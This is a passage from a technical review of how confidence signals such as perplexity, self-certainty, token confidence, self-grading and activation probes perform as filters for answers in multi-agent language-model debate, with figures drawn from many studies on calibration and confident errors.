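These experiments differ from a debate in how many answers remain after filtering. Fu and colleagues start with 512 traces and still have about 51 after the strictest filter, so a vote can outweigh individual mistakes. If each remaining trace were independently right 60% of the time, the vote would be right about 93% of the time. Tian and colleagues keep one answer of three, so at the same accuracy the next prompt would contain a wrong answer 40% of the time.

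In a debate, every agent reads the surviving solution, so a bad choice can mislead all of them. This differs from voting, where the traces are not read again after the vote.

A test with fewer samples gives some idea of how well confidence works at the scale of a debate. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) tested Deep Think with Confidence on a model with half a billion parameters. On GSM8K, it scored 21.7% with two samples and 26.9% with four, compared with 19.3% and 25.3% for a plain vote at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature of the plain vote to 0.6 raised its four-sample score to 36.2%, a much larger gain than the confidence score provided. A model this weak may not be representative, but the small effect is a reason not to expect the gains from 512 traces to carry over to a debate.

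### Using only the least likely tokens

Another way to stop easy tokens from hiding a problem is to leave them out. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace's confidence as the average probability of its least likely 10% of tokens, which is 50 tokens in a 500-token answer. In the earlier example, the answer with one wrong number scores 0.931 and the answer with a probability of 0.94 throughout scores 0.940. The second answer therefore ranks higher by this measure, whereas the first ranked higher by perplexity.

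Pathak and colleagues compared models by the quality of their most confident reasoning, and the choice of tokens mattered little for that purpose. The rankings of nine models were almost the same when they used the average log-probability of the whole trace, with a rank correlation of 0.983. Perplexity is a direct function of that average, so it would order the traces identically. But this result is about ranking models, and the choice of tokens could still change the order of three answers to one question.

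Their main result is more relevant to reuse. They sampled 16 traces per problem and had GPT-4o-mini grade the reasoning from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence and factual grounding. They then averaged the four grades and rescaled the average to 0–100. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, narrowing the selection from the most confident half of the traces to the most confident tenth raised the average grade from 72.2 to 79.9. The same change lowered Phi-4-Reasoning's average grade from 81.5 to 69.7.

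Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces still had the right final answer 79.3% of the time, the highest share of any model. Many of them contained a correct answer surrounded by degenerate text. That text wouldn't affect a majority vote, which counts only final answers, but in a debate the whole trace would be included in the next prompt.

### Self-certainty

The average that Fu and colleagues take over a whole trace is adapted from a measure called self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduced in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. It uses the model's whole vocabulary of $V$ tokens instead of the top $k$:

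$$S_i = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log\frac{1}{p_i(v)} - \log V.$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, and self-certainty is the average of $S_i$ over the whole answer.

The score is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's predictions from a uniform distribution. It is 0 if the model assigns every token the same probability, and it grows as the predictions become less uniform.

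A high score doesn't always mean that the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.298, 0.001 and 0.001 give a higher score, 2.46, even though the second token now has almost 30% of the probability. Most of the score comes from how close to zero the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

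Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty directly with perplexity, which makes their work more relevant to Tian and colleagues' filter than Fu and colleagues' is. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 64 answers to each question in a mathematics test, then they used each measure to pick the best of the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. Accuracy kept rising up to 64 answers only with self-certainty. With the other measures, including perplexity, it leveled off or declined after 16, and those measures also tended to favor longer responses.

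One of their examples suggests a reason. A solution to a quadratic equation had an error in its first step but no mistakes in the calculations after that. Self-certainty was lower for those later steps than for the matching steps of a correct solution. Perplexity was about the same for both, since a step that is consistent with an earlier error is still easy to predict.

Perplexity helped to pick better answers when there were few to choose from. A debate has only three answers, so the decline with larger pools is less of a concern.

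Choosing a single answer by confidence was still worse than voting, even with self-certainty. On MATH, taking the first usable answer scored 49.1%, choosing among 64 answers by self-certainty scored 56.7%, and a plain majority vote scored 63.4%.

Kang and colleagues did better by combining self-certainty with voting. They ranked $N$ answers by self-certainty and gave the answer in place $r$ a weight of $(N-r+1)^p$ in the vote. With $p=0$, this is a plain vote. As $p$ grows, the top answer gets a larger share of the total weight, until it decides the result alone. With 64 answers and $p=1.2$, accuracy on MATH was 64.1%.

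The best value of $p$ was 0.5 with 8 answers and 1.2 with 64, so agreement needed more weight when there were fewer answers. Suppose two of three agents agree and the third has the most confident answer. With $p=0.5$, the pair wins with 2.41 votes to the third agent's 1.73. Keeping only the most confident answer corresponds to an infinitely large $p$, but judging by this trend, small groups need a small $p$. The comparison isn't exact, because a debate filter chooses text for the agents to read, and they can still reject it.

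### Pruning by the probability of the whole path

In *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) score a solution, or "path", by its total probability, without averaging over its length. They call this score "perplexity" in their analysis, which can be confusing.

They favor probabilities because a vote is a noisy way to find out which answer a model is most likely to give. If a model gives an answer 60% of the time, the share of that answer among three samples has a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The probability of a sampled path is known exactly. But this advantage shrinks for long solutions, because every path is improbable. A 500-token answer with a probability of 0.95 per token has a total probability of about 7 in a trillion, so three samples cover almost none of the ways the model could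 have answered.

The method has two steps:

1. The software fits two overlapping distributions to the path probabilities, one for high values and one for low values. It removes the paths that more likely belong to the low group, except those above the overall average.
2. It adds up the probabilities of the remaining distinct paths to each answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

With the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2-Math-Plus and 64 samples per problem, this method scored 51.95% on MATH, compared with 50.57% for a majority vote and 46.99% for picking the single path with the lowest perplexity. Across three models and four sets of mathematics problems, picking by perplexity scored lower than the vote in 11 of 12 comparisons. As in Kang and colleagues' tests, probabilities were more useful for adjusting a vote than for replacing it.

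Weighting three debate answers by total probability would strongly favor short ones. At a probability of 0.95 per token, a 500-token solution gets 169 times the weight of a 600-token one. If two agents agreed in 600 tokens each, a third who disagreed in 500 would outweigh them both. Li and colleagues also tried weighting votes by path probability and found that equal weights were the most robust choice.

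### What access the scores need

Perplexity needs only one probability for each token in the answer, and the model has already computed it. The other measures need more data. For a 500-token answer and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the amounts are:

| Measure | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|
| Perplexity, or the least likely 10% of tokens | 500 |
| Token confidence with the top 20 candidates | 10,000 |
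| Self-certainty | 50 million |

Anyone who runs an open model can obtain all of these. Fu and colleagues used vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and requested the top 20 candidate tokens at each position. Scoring finished traces requires nothing else, but they had to change vLLM's code to stop a trace early. Self-certainty is practical only where the software can compute it during generation, because outputting the full distribution for every token would be very slow.

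Even when a commercial service returns token probabilities, a designer has to check whether they cover a reasoning model's reasoning or only its final reply. If the service hides the reasoning, the perplexity covers only text written after the model has reached its conclusion. A model that has already worked out $72 in its reasoning will give "$72" a high probability in its reply, whether or not that is correct, so right and wrong replies may both have a perplexity close to 1. Any remaining difference would mostly reflect wording.

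When a service returns no probabilities, a separate open model can compute each answer's perplexity. This requires processing about as much extra text as self-grading with a shared mask, so perplexity loses much of its efficiency advantage. The score's meaning also changes, because it now measures how improbable the text is under the second model. A weaker model can assign an answer low probability simply because the answer is more advanced than anything that model would write.

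## When wrong answers have low perplexity

Perplexity gives every token in an answer the same weight, including the one that decides whether the answer is right. Suppose a model writes a 20-token answer and guesses the one decisive digit incorrectly. If that digit has a probability of 0.05 and the other 19 tokens have 0.98 each, the perplexity is about 1.18. A correct answer with a probability of 0.8 for every token has a higher perplexity of 1.25, so a filter that selects the answer with lower perplexity keeps the wrong one.

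The guess affects perplexity even less in a longer answer, as in the earlier 500-token example. Averaging only the least likely tenth of the tokens, as Pathak and colleagues do, would rank the correct answer first here too.

The tokens after a mistake can still have high probability. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) observed that the later tokens of short factual answers are often nearly certain, whether or not the answer is right. Once a model has written "Miley", the next word is almost sure to be "Cyrus", even if the question was about someone else. They therefore scored only the first token of the answer, skipping openings such as "The answer is". That doesn't work for a page of mathematics, where the decisive token could be anywhere.

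### Scores that mostly measure length

The lowest-window score was designed to stop easy text from hiding a bad stretch, but it may largely measure trace length. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this on 8,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with 16 traces for each of 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. The AUROCs below compare right and wrong traces for the same problem.

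| Ranking | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking the traces from shortest to longest, which needs no probabilities, beat the confidence score on MATH500 and tied it on GSM8K. For the last row, Mallappa fitted a line predicting each trace's confidence from the logarithm of its length, then ranked the traces by the difference between their actual and predicted confidence. This ranking was indistinguishable from chance on both datasets.

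Part of the reason is that a minimum tends to fall as the number of values grows. The expected result of one die roll is 3.5, but the expected lowest result of five rolls is about 1.6. A longer trace has more windows, so at least one of them is more likely to be low.

The lowest window average keeps falling as the trace continues because confidence drifts slowly, staying somewhat high or low for long stretches, so the ups and downs within a window don't cancel out. If confidence varied independently from token to token, averaging 2,048 values would shrink their standard deviation by a factor of about 45, and every window would have nearly the same average.

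Mallappa confirmed this within single traces, where differences in problem difficulty or solution quality could not affect the result. Lowest-window confidence fell by 0.74 as the examined part of a MATH500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Shuffling the tokens, which keeps the same values but destroys the slow drift, reduced the fall to about 0.15. The fall was 1.10 for an artificial signal with the same pattern of drift but no other structure, so drift alone is enough to explain the effect.

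Controlling for length may also remove some real information. A model whose reasoning has gone wrong might both write more and become less confident, and the adjustment would attribute the overlap between the two to length. Even so, a confidence score is no use to a filter if it adds no information beyond the token count.

The study covers one small model at one temperature, and only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Its voting results are weak evidence about filtering on MATH500. A plain vote was right on 92.0% of the problems and at least one trace was right on 92.5%, so a perfect filter could have gotten only one more problem right. Fu and colleagues reported their gains for larger models on harder problems, where length may be less informative.

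Mallappa measured token confidence instead of perplexity. The closest equivalent in the study, average confidence over the whole trace, also did no better than chance once the effect of length was removed. Among correct MATH500 traces, however, the average was almost unrelated to length, with a rank correlation of −0.08 compared with −0.50 for the lowest window. Perplexity is also an average, so it should avoid the problem with minimums, but it can depend on length in other ways. In Kang and colleagues' tests, perplexity tended to favor longer responses. If shorter solutions are more often right, as they were in Mallappa's data, that preference would make the filter less accurate.

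### Reading the shape of the confidence curve

A trained program can extract more from the same numbers. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small neural network to predict whether a trace's final answer is right. Its only input is the trace's last 2,048 token-confidence values.

They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Mallappa, with 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions from GSM8K, MATH and the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU. They trained the network on half of the questions and ran the final test on 300 unseen ones. The network separated right traces from wrong ones better than tail confidence did. Short windows near the end of a trace were generally more informative than earlier ones, which fits Fu and colleagues' finding that the beginning was useless.

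Part of this ability may still come from length. Liu and colleagues report no comparison with a ranking by length, and the network's input shows where a trace shorter than 2,048 tokens begins. But the network also separated right from wrong traces when Liu and colleagues included only traces of at least 2,048 tokens, which all give it an input of the same size. Mallappa also found a faint signal of this kind. Wrong traces fluctuated more rapidly from one token to the next, and ranking by this alone still gave an AUROC of about 0.55 on both tests after the effect of length was removed.

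The practical gain was small. The table shows accuracy when each trace's vote is weighted by its score, and when a filter keeps only the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Top 10% by tail confidence | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Vote weighted by the network | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

With 300 test questions, the network beats a plain vote by about two questions on GSM8K and MMLU and by less than one on MATH. On ReClor, a set of logical reading questions with plausible wrong options, the network did only modestly better than chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but much better with a 7-billion-parameter one. Training the network also requires thousands of traces with known answers, which aren't needed to use perplexity.

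### Why a confident model must sometimes be wrong

Even a perplexity score that averaged perfectly and ignored length would fail when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove that such cases must exist for the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones. The proof covers most current types of language model and assumes that the model always outputs its most likely token.

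Suppose there is a sequence that the model copies correctly at every length, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$. The argument then has four steps:

1. Take the first $N$ bits of that sequence and flip one of them to make a new string, $\beta_N$.
2. An earlier theorem shows that changing a small enough fraction of the input barely changes the model's predictions. One bit in $N$ is a tiny fraction when $N$ is large.
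3. The model therefore responds to $\beta_N$ with the original string, which is wrong in one place.
4. The correct copy of $\beta_N$ still has low perplexity. Only the flipped bit is improbable, and the average spreads its cost over all $N$ bits.

Formally, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and every large enough $N$, there is a string that the model fails to copy even though

$$\log \text{PPL}(\beta_N) < -\log(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon.$$

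For example, if the model gives each of 999 bits in a 1,000-bit string a probability of 0.999 and the flipped bit 0.001, the correct copy has a perplexity of 1.008, compared with 1.001 for a string that the model copies correctly. A test with Gemma 3 4B compared strings of zeros with strings of zeros that end in a one. As the strings grew, the probability of copying the second kind correctly fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two kinds moved closer together. The results were noisy because the model sometimes tried to end its reply early.

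The theorem concerns the perplexity of the correct string, which the model did not write, but the same reasoning applies to a debate filter, which measures the perplexity of the model's own answers. In the 1,000-bit example, every token in the model's wrong answer has a probability close to 0.999, so the answer's perplexity is about 1.001. If one agent produced the correct copy, with a perplexity of 1.008, the filter would discard it and keep the wrong answer.

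Copying long strings is an unusual task, and the proof doesn't show how often such failures occur on ordinary questions. The closest everyday equivalent is probably when a model sees a familiar problem with one detail changed and gives the solution to the original.

Veličković and colleagues' other main result is about using perplexity to choose between models, and it doesn't apply to choosing between answers. Researchers compare models by computing perplexity on text known to be correct, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A model that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 scores worse than one that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8. A debate filter has no correct text, so it computes perplexity on whatever the model wrote, and a confident mistake scores well.

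### Confident errors about facts

The model may be certain of a wrong answer even when it knows the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave the answer consistently, both when always choosing the most likely token and in several random samples. They then changed the prompt slightly, for example by adding an introduction from a child who wants help with a school project, and collected the questions the model now got wrong.

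Between 10% and 40% of these errors had confidence above the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In one case, when asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, a version of Mistral answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99. It had correctly named the publisher, Scholastic, without the introduction.

The same confident errors recurred under two different introductions far more often than chance would predict. All the agents in a debate receive the question in the same wording, so wording that triggers a confident error in one may trigger it in all of them, leaving the filter no right answer to keep. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), found that 9% to 43% of errors on questions the models could answer were made with high certainty. Most were not, so low confidence still helps to identify many of these errors.

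When a model doesn't know the answer, it often gives a familiar one instead. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They estimated how popular each person or place was from links on Wikipedia pages in different languages. In about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, the person or place it gave was more popular than the correct one.

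The pattern was clearest for basketball players, where the median wrong city had 186 links and the median correct city had 75. ChatGPT also kept giving the same few cities, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. For film directors, the median wrong answer was less popular than the right one, so popularity doesn't explain every wrong answer.

Across the six models, wrong answers had an average token probability of 0.765. For films and songs, the models were more confident in a wrong answer if it often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the subject of the question. A film's producer, for example, appears with the film almost as often as its director does. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family showed this tendency as strongly as smaller ones. Low perplexity therefore doesn't show whether a name is probable because it is correct or because it often appears near the other words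 in the question.

Common misconceptions are a harder case because the wrong answer was repeated many times in the model's training data. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that many people get wrong, on subjects such as health, law and finance. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the false answers appear frequently in training data. A model that imitates its training text well will therefore assign low perplexity to some of them. In the original tests, larger models tended to be less truthful. One version of the test offers several options and counts the one with the highest log-probability as the model's answer, which is similar to selecting the lowest-perplexity answer from a debate.

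Self-grading may not catch these errors either. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a wrong answer a "delusion" if the model is at least as confident in it as it is, on average, in its right answers. When told to refuse questions they could not answer, models were more likely to stand by delusions than by other wrong answers.

### What training does to token probabilities

Many of these confident errors come from post-training, the training that follows once a model has learned to predict text in pretraining. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 22,267 factual questions to compare five models before and after post-training. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95, or equivalently, if its perplexity was at most 1.053.

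| Model | Confident wrong answers, before | After | Share of confident answers that were right, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

Before the later training, a perplexity this low reliably indicated a right answer. Afterwards, 11% to 26% of answers with perplexity this low were wrong. Part of the change is explained by the models answering fewer questions correctly in their chat format. Removing the chat format reduced the number of confident errors, but three models tested this way still made 4 to 14 times as many as before the training.

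Lowest-perplexity selection has no cutoff, so a general rise in confidence would not harm it if right answers still had lower perplexity than wrong ones. But sampling again often produced no better answer to select. In 68.4% of the confident errors, repeated samples gave the same false name. The AUROC of semantic entropy, a score based on how much sampled answers differ in meaning, fell from 0.78 to 0.51.

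Pretraining and reinforcement learning affect a model's confidence differently. Suppose a model faces many questions of one type, on which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Pretraining penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the text that comes next, and the average penalty is smallest if the model gives A a probability of 0.6. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers. Choosing A 60% of the time and B otherwise earns a reward on 52% of questions, while always choosing A earns one on 60%. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

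In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in more than 650 experiments. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Models with only pretraining were well calibrated when they answered immediately, while many models with later training were overconfident. In one model family with versions from each training stage, training on example answers harmed calibration only slightly, but training on preferences between answers made it much worse.

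Reasoning before answering also made calibration worse, even in models that had only been pretrained. On math problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the samples. A model usually can't predict its final answer before it works through the problem, so its early token probabilities can't reflect its chance of being right. Most of a debate answer is this kind of reasoning.

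The most direct evidence about perplexity comes from *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, by Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and measured the average log-probability per token in its answers. This is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so higher values mean lower perplexity. Before training, right answers generally had higher values than wrong ones. Training raised both and narrowed the gap.

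The gap narrowed further when the researchers encouraged the model to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens, and stayed wider when they rewarded it for spreading probability out. A narrower gap makes ranking harder only if the scores within each group vary as much as before, and Jin and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure the ranking directly. Their comparison also combines answers to different questions. The comparison suggests that training weakens perplexity as a filter but doesn't measure by how much.

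Developers can limit the sharpening by penalizing a model during training for moving far from the original model. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), a model trained with GRPO had a calibration error of 0.210 without this penalty and 0.125 with it. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that the sharpening came mainly from training examples with high rewards. If a model becomes more confident mostly on the kinds of answers it gets right, some of the extra confidence is justified.

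### How sampling changes the errors that remain

Temperature affects both which mistakes reach the filter and how they score. Suppose the right digit at some point in a calculation has a probability of 0.95 and a wrong one has 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the wrong digit about once in 20 attempts. At 0.2, the setting that Tian and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it picks the wrong digit less than once in two million attempts.

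Perplexity is best at catching slips like this, because the wrong digit is much less probable than the right one, but low temperature removes them before the filter runs. In most of the errors that remain, the wrong token is the most probable one, so perplexity favors the wrong answer. If the wrong digit has a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3, the right digit raises an answer's perplexity more than the wrong one does. The right digit appears in 30% of answers at a temperature of 1 but only 1.4% at 0.2, so at the lower temperature the filter rarely has a right answer to choose.

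Low temperature can still improve accuracy by preventing careless mistakes. But filtering then helps less, and the result of comparing filtered and unfiltered debate at one temperature may not hold at another.

A similar sharpening can occur when a model trains on its own answers. Many systems use "top-p" sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 0.95. At that setting, the system always picks a token whose probability is 0.95 or more. The training text then contains no alternatives at those points, so the model learns to be more certain. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that repeated rounds of this training steadily concentrated the model's probabilities. In principle, training on unfiltered samples has no such tendency on average.

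### Many ways to phrase one right answer

Perplexity is calculated from the probability of one specific wording of an answer. Because a model divides its probability among different wordings, the right answer can have a high total probability even when no single wording of it does.

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) shows how much wording can change an answer's probability. The researchers asked a model to describe a person who had practiced for a driving test for months. The model gave the correct option, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. When they replaced it with "dedicated", which means almost the same, the probability was 0.94. To address this, they paraphrased each answer by translating it into another language and back, then added up the probabilities of all the versions.

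A perplexity filter can keep the less likely answer when the probability of the more likely one is split among several phrasings. Suppose a model gives the right answer 70% of the time, divided equally among five phrasings, and a wrong answer 30% of the time, always in the same words. Each phrasing of the right answer then has a probability of 0.14. If every version is four tokens long, each phrasing of the right answer has a perplexity of 1.63, and the wrong answer has a perplexity of 1.35. The filter keeps the wrong answer whenever at least one of three agents writes it, which happens in 66% of debates. A majority vote among the same three agents would be right 78% of the time.

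Right and wrong solutions of several hundred tokens can both be worded in many ways, so differences in wording are more likely to add noise to perplexity than to consistently favor either. The risk of favoring wrong answers is greater when answers are short and factual, especially when the wrong answer is a saying that people usually repeat in the same words.

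## The two signals compared with each other and with other checks

Taubenfeld and colleagues scored the same answers by both self-grading and perplexity. One of their four scores was the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which is 1 divided by its perplexity and so ranks answers exactly as lowest-perplexity selection does. The other three came from asking the model about its answer. They tested nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. Each model wrote 30 answers per question on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

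| Score | Right answer ranked above wrong one | Relative accuracy gain from weighting a vote of ten |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 62.3% | 1.1% |
| Perplexity | 59.0% | 0.8% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.4% |
| 0-or-1 label | 52.2% | 0.2% |

Perplexity ranks answers less accurately than the probability behind the label but more accurately than the label itself. If ties count as half a win, the label's 52.2% means the models rated right answers 1 only 4.4 percentage points more often than wrong answers to the same question. A mask made from those labels would be hardly better than a random one. Tian and colleagues' grader probably does better, because it can discuss the solution before choosing a label.

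In the earlier example of three answers that are each right 60% of the time, 59.0% is just enough to match a majority vote. Perplexity would pick a right answer 66% of the time, and the vote 65%.

Picking the answer with the highest P(True), the better of the two scores, was 1.9% less accurate in relative terms than a plain vote with five answers and 4.5% less accurate with ten. Using P(True) only to break ties raised accuracy by 1.3% with five answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues didn't repeat this test with perplexity, but replacing the vote with it would probably reduce accuracy more, since perplexity ranks answers less well.

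Results varied widely around the averages. P(True) ranked 81.4% of pairs correctly for a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K, but only 53.5% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Big-Bench Hard. In a test with Gemma 2 9B on MATH, the ranking became steadily more reliable as the gap between the two P(True) scores grew.

### Why other comparisons disagree

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six ways of detecting hallucinations in 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Self-evaluation had the highest AUROC, 0.688, followed by agreement among five samples at 0.638. A separate judge model scored 0.510, and a method that retrieved sources scored 0.454, worse than chance.

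This is weak evidence for self-grading. The models were wrong on 2.5% of the questions in one set and 93% in another, and the AUROCs pool all the sets, so a score can do well by reacting to the type of question. When Cherif instead averaged the results for each combination of model and question set, agreement scored 0.686 and self-evaluation 0.627, reversing the order of the top two. Cherif flipped the direction of three other scores after seeing that they rated right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Cherif also describes self-evaluation inconsistently, as the model rating its own claims in the methods section and as a comparison of several responses in the results.

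In *Circe*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about self-grading. They tested 12 existing scores and a new one, also called Circe, on five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Type of question | P(True) | Perplexity | Circe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Reasoning | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Knowledge | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
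| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

P(True) was worse than chance for all four types of question. Its lowest AUROC, 0.30, came from Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics. Reversing the scores would raise this to 0.70, so they did contain information about which answers were right. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested the same model on the same two mathematics sets, and P(True) ranked the right answer higher in 65.5% of pairs on GSM8K and 59.0% on MATH. The two measures aren't identical, but a gap this large suggests that the prompt, or the way the software read the probability, caused much of the problem.

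Miao and colleagues' results also include a real example of the pooling problem. For Llama-3-8B, P(True) averaged an AUROC of 0.44 on GSM8K and MATH, and 0.50 on two reasoning sets, including the difficult TheoremQA. Its AUROC rose to 0.79 when the researchers pooled answers to GSM8K and TheoremQA. Much of that rise probably came from telling easy questions from hard ones.

### Short answers and long text

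Both signals do better on short factual answers than on long ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for invented names, dates and citations in text from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. To test self-grading, they showed the model a sentence from its own reply and asked whether it contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on short answers to TriviaQA questions, but 0.58 to 0.68 on long replies. The larger model did better. Training the models for this task improved the results only slightly.

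They compared these results with a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that represent each token inside the model. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations for token $i$ at one layer, the probe computes

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b),$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost once it has been trained. Obeso and colleagues trained theirs on about 25,000 labeled replies. The table gives AUROCs for the 8-billion-parameter model and then the 70-billion-parameter one.

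| Score | TriviaQA | Long factual replies | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the least likely token | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.76, 0.71 | 0.71, 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.85, 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.85, 0.87 | 0.85, 0.86 |

The "perplexity" here is 1 divided by the probability of the least likely token in a name or date or, for MATH, in the whole solution. This measure doesn't average over tokens, which would hide an isolated wrong one, so a debate filter that averages over a full solution may do worse. The self-grading results come from whole sentences rather than single names, so they can't be placed in the same ranking.

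None of these figures measures how well a probe would choose among three answers in a debate. For TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues kept only questions on which five sampled answers were all right or all wrong, so a filter would have no right answers to separate from wrong ones. For MATH, they scored one solution per problem. The probe's MATH result is still notable because its training examples were about facts rather than mathematics.

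Other work also finds that a model's activations contain information that its stated confidence doesn't. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes cases in which stated confidence was near chance while probes of the activations had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same items. Token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also did much better than stated confidence. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) had found that token probabilities generally tracked correctness more closely than stated confidence did.

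### Using activations without training a probe

Circe combines perplexity with two scores from the model's activations. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the result. The first score measures whether the changes that attention makes in early layers point in the same direction as the changes it causes in the feed-forward steps of later layers. These directions tended to align more closely for right answers. The second score measures how far the answer's representation moves, and how much it turns, from layer to layer.

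The third score is $1/(1+\log \text{PPL})$, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity. Averaged over the five models, the AUROC was 0.595 for the perplexity score alone, 0.689 for the two activation scores together, and 0.718 for all three. Perplexity was the weakest of the three by itself, but it added information that the activation scores lacked.

Miao and colleagues call Circe training-free, but they used questions with known answers to choose the weights for combining the scores, separately for each type of question. On GSM8K, Circe added about 18% to the time needed to write an answer. It also requires access to the model's activations, which most commercial services don't provide.

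### Whether the two signals can back each other up

Two imperfect scores are most useful together when they make different mistakes. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question and found that P(True) ranked the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs and perplexity did so in 59.0%. If their errors were independent, the two scores would agree on 52% of pairs, and the answer they agreed on would be right 70% of the time. If they agreed on 70% of pairs, with the same individual accuracies, that answer would be right only 65% of the time.

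Counting the two preferences does not beat P(True) alone in either case. When the scores disagree, following P(True) is still the best choice, so the overall accuracy stays at 62.3%. A combination can only improve on this by using the size of the scores, for example by letting perplexity decide when the two P(True) values are nearly equal. Agreement between the scores could also help decide when to keep just one answer and when to leave the debate unfiltered.

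The two signals' errors probably overlap. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had models choose the better of two chatbot replies and compared their choices with people's. Most of the models favored the reply with lower perplexity, and several did so more strongly than people did. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same pattern. For most models, the preference was about the same whether or not one of the replies was their own.

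When copies of one model debate, the same model writes and grades the answers. The perplexity that influences its grades is therefore nearly the same as the one the perplexity filter uses, differing only because the prompts differ. A fluent wrong answer may pass both checks for the same reason, and the second check would then add little.

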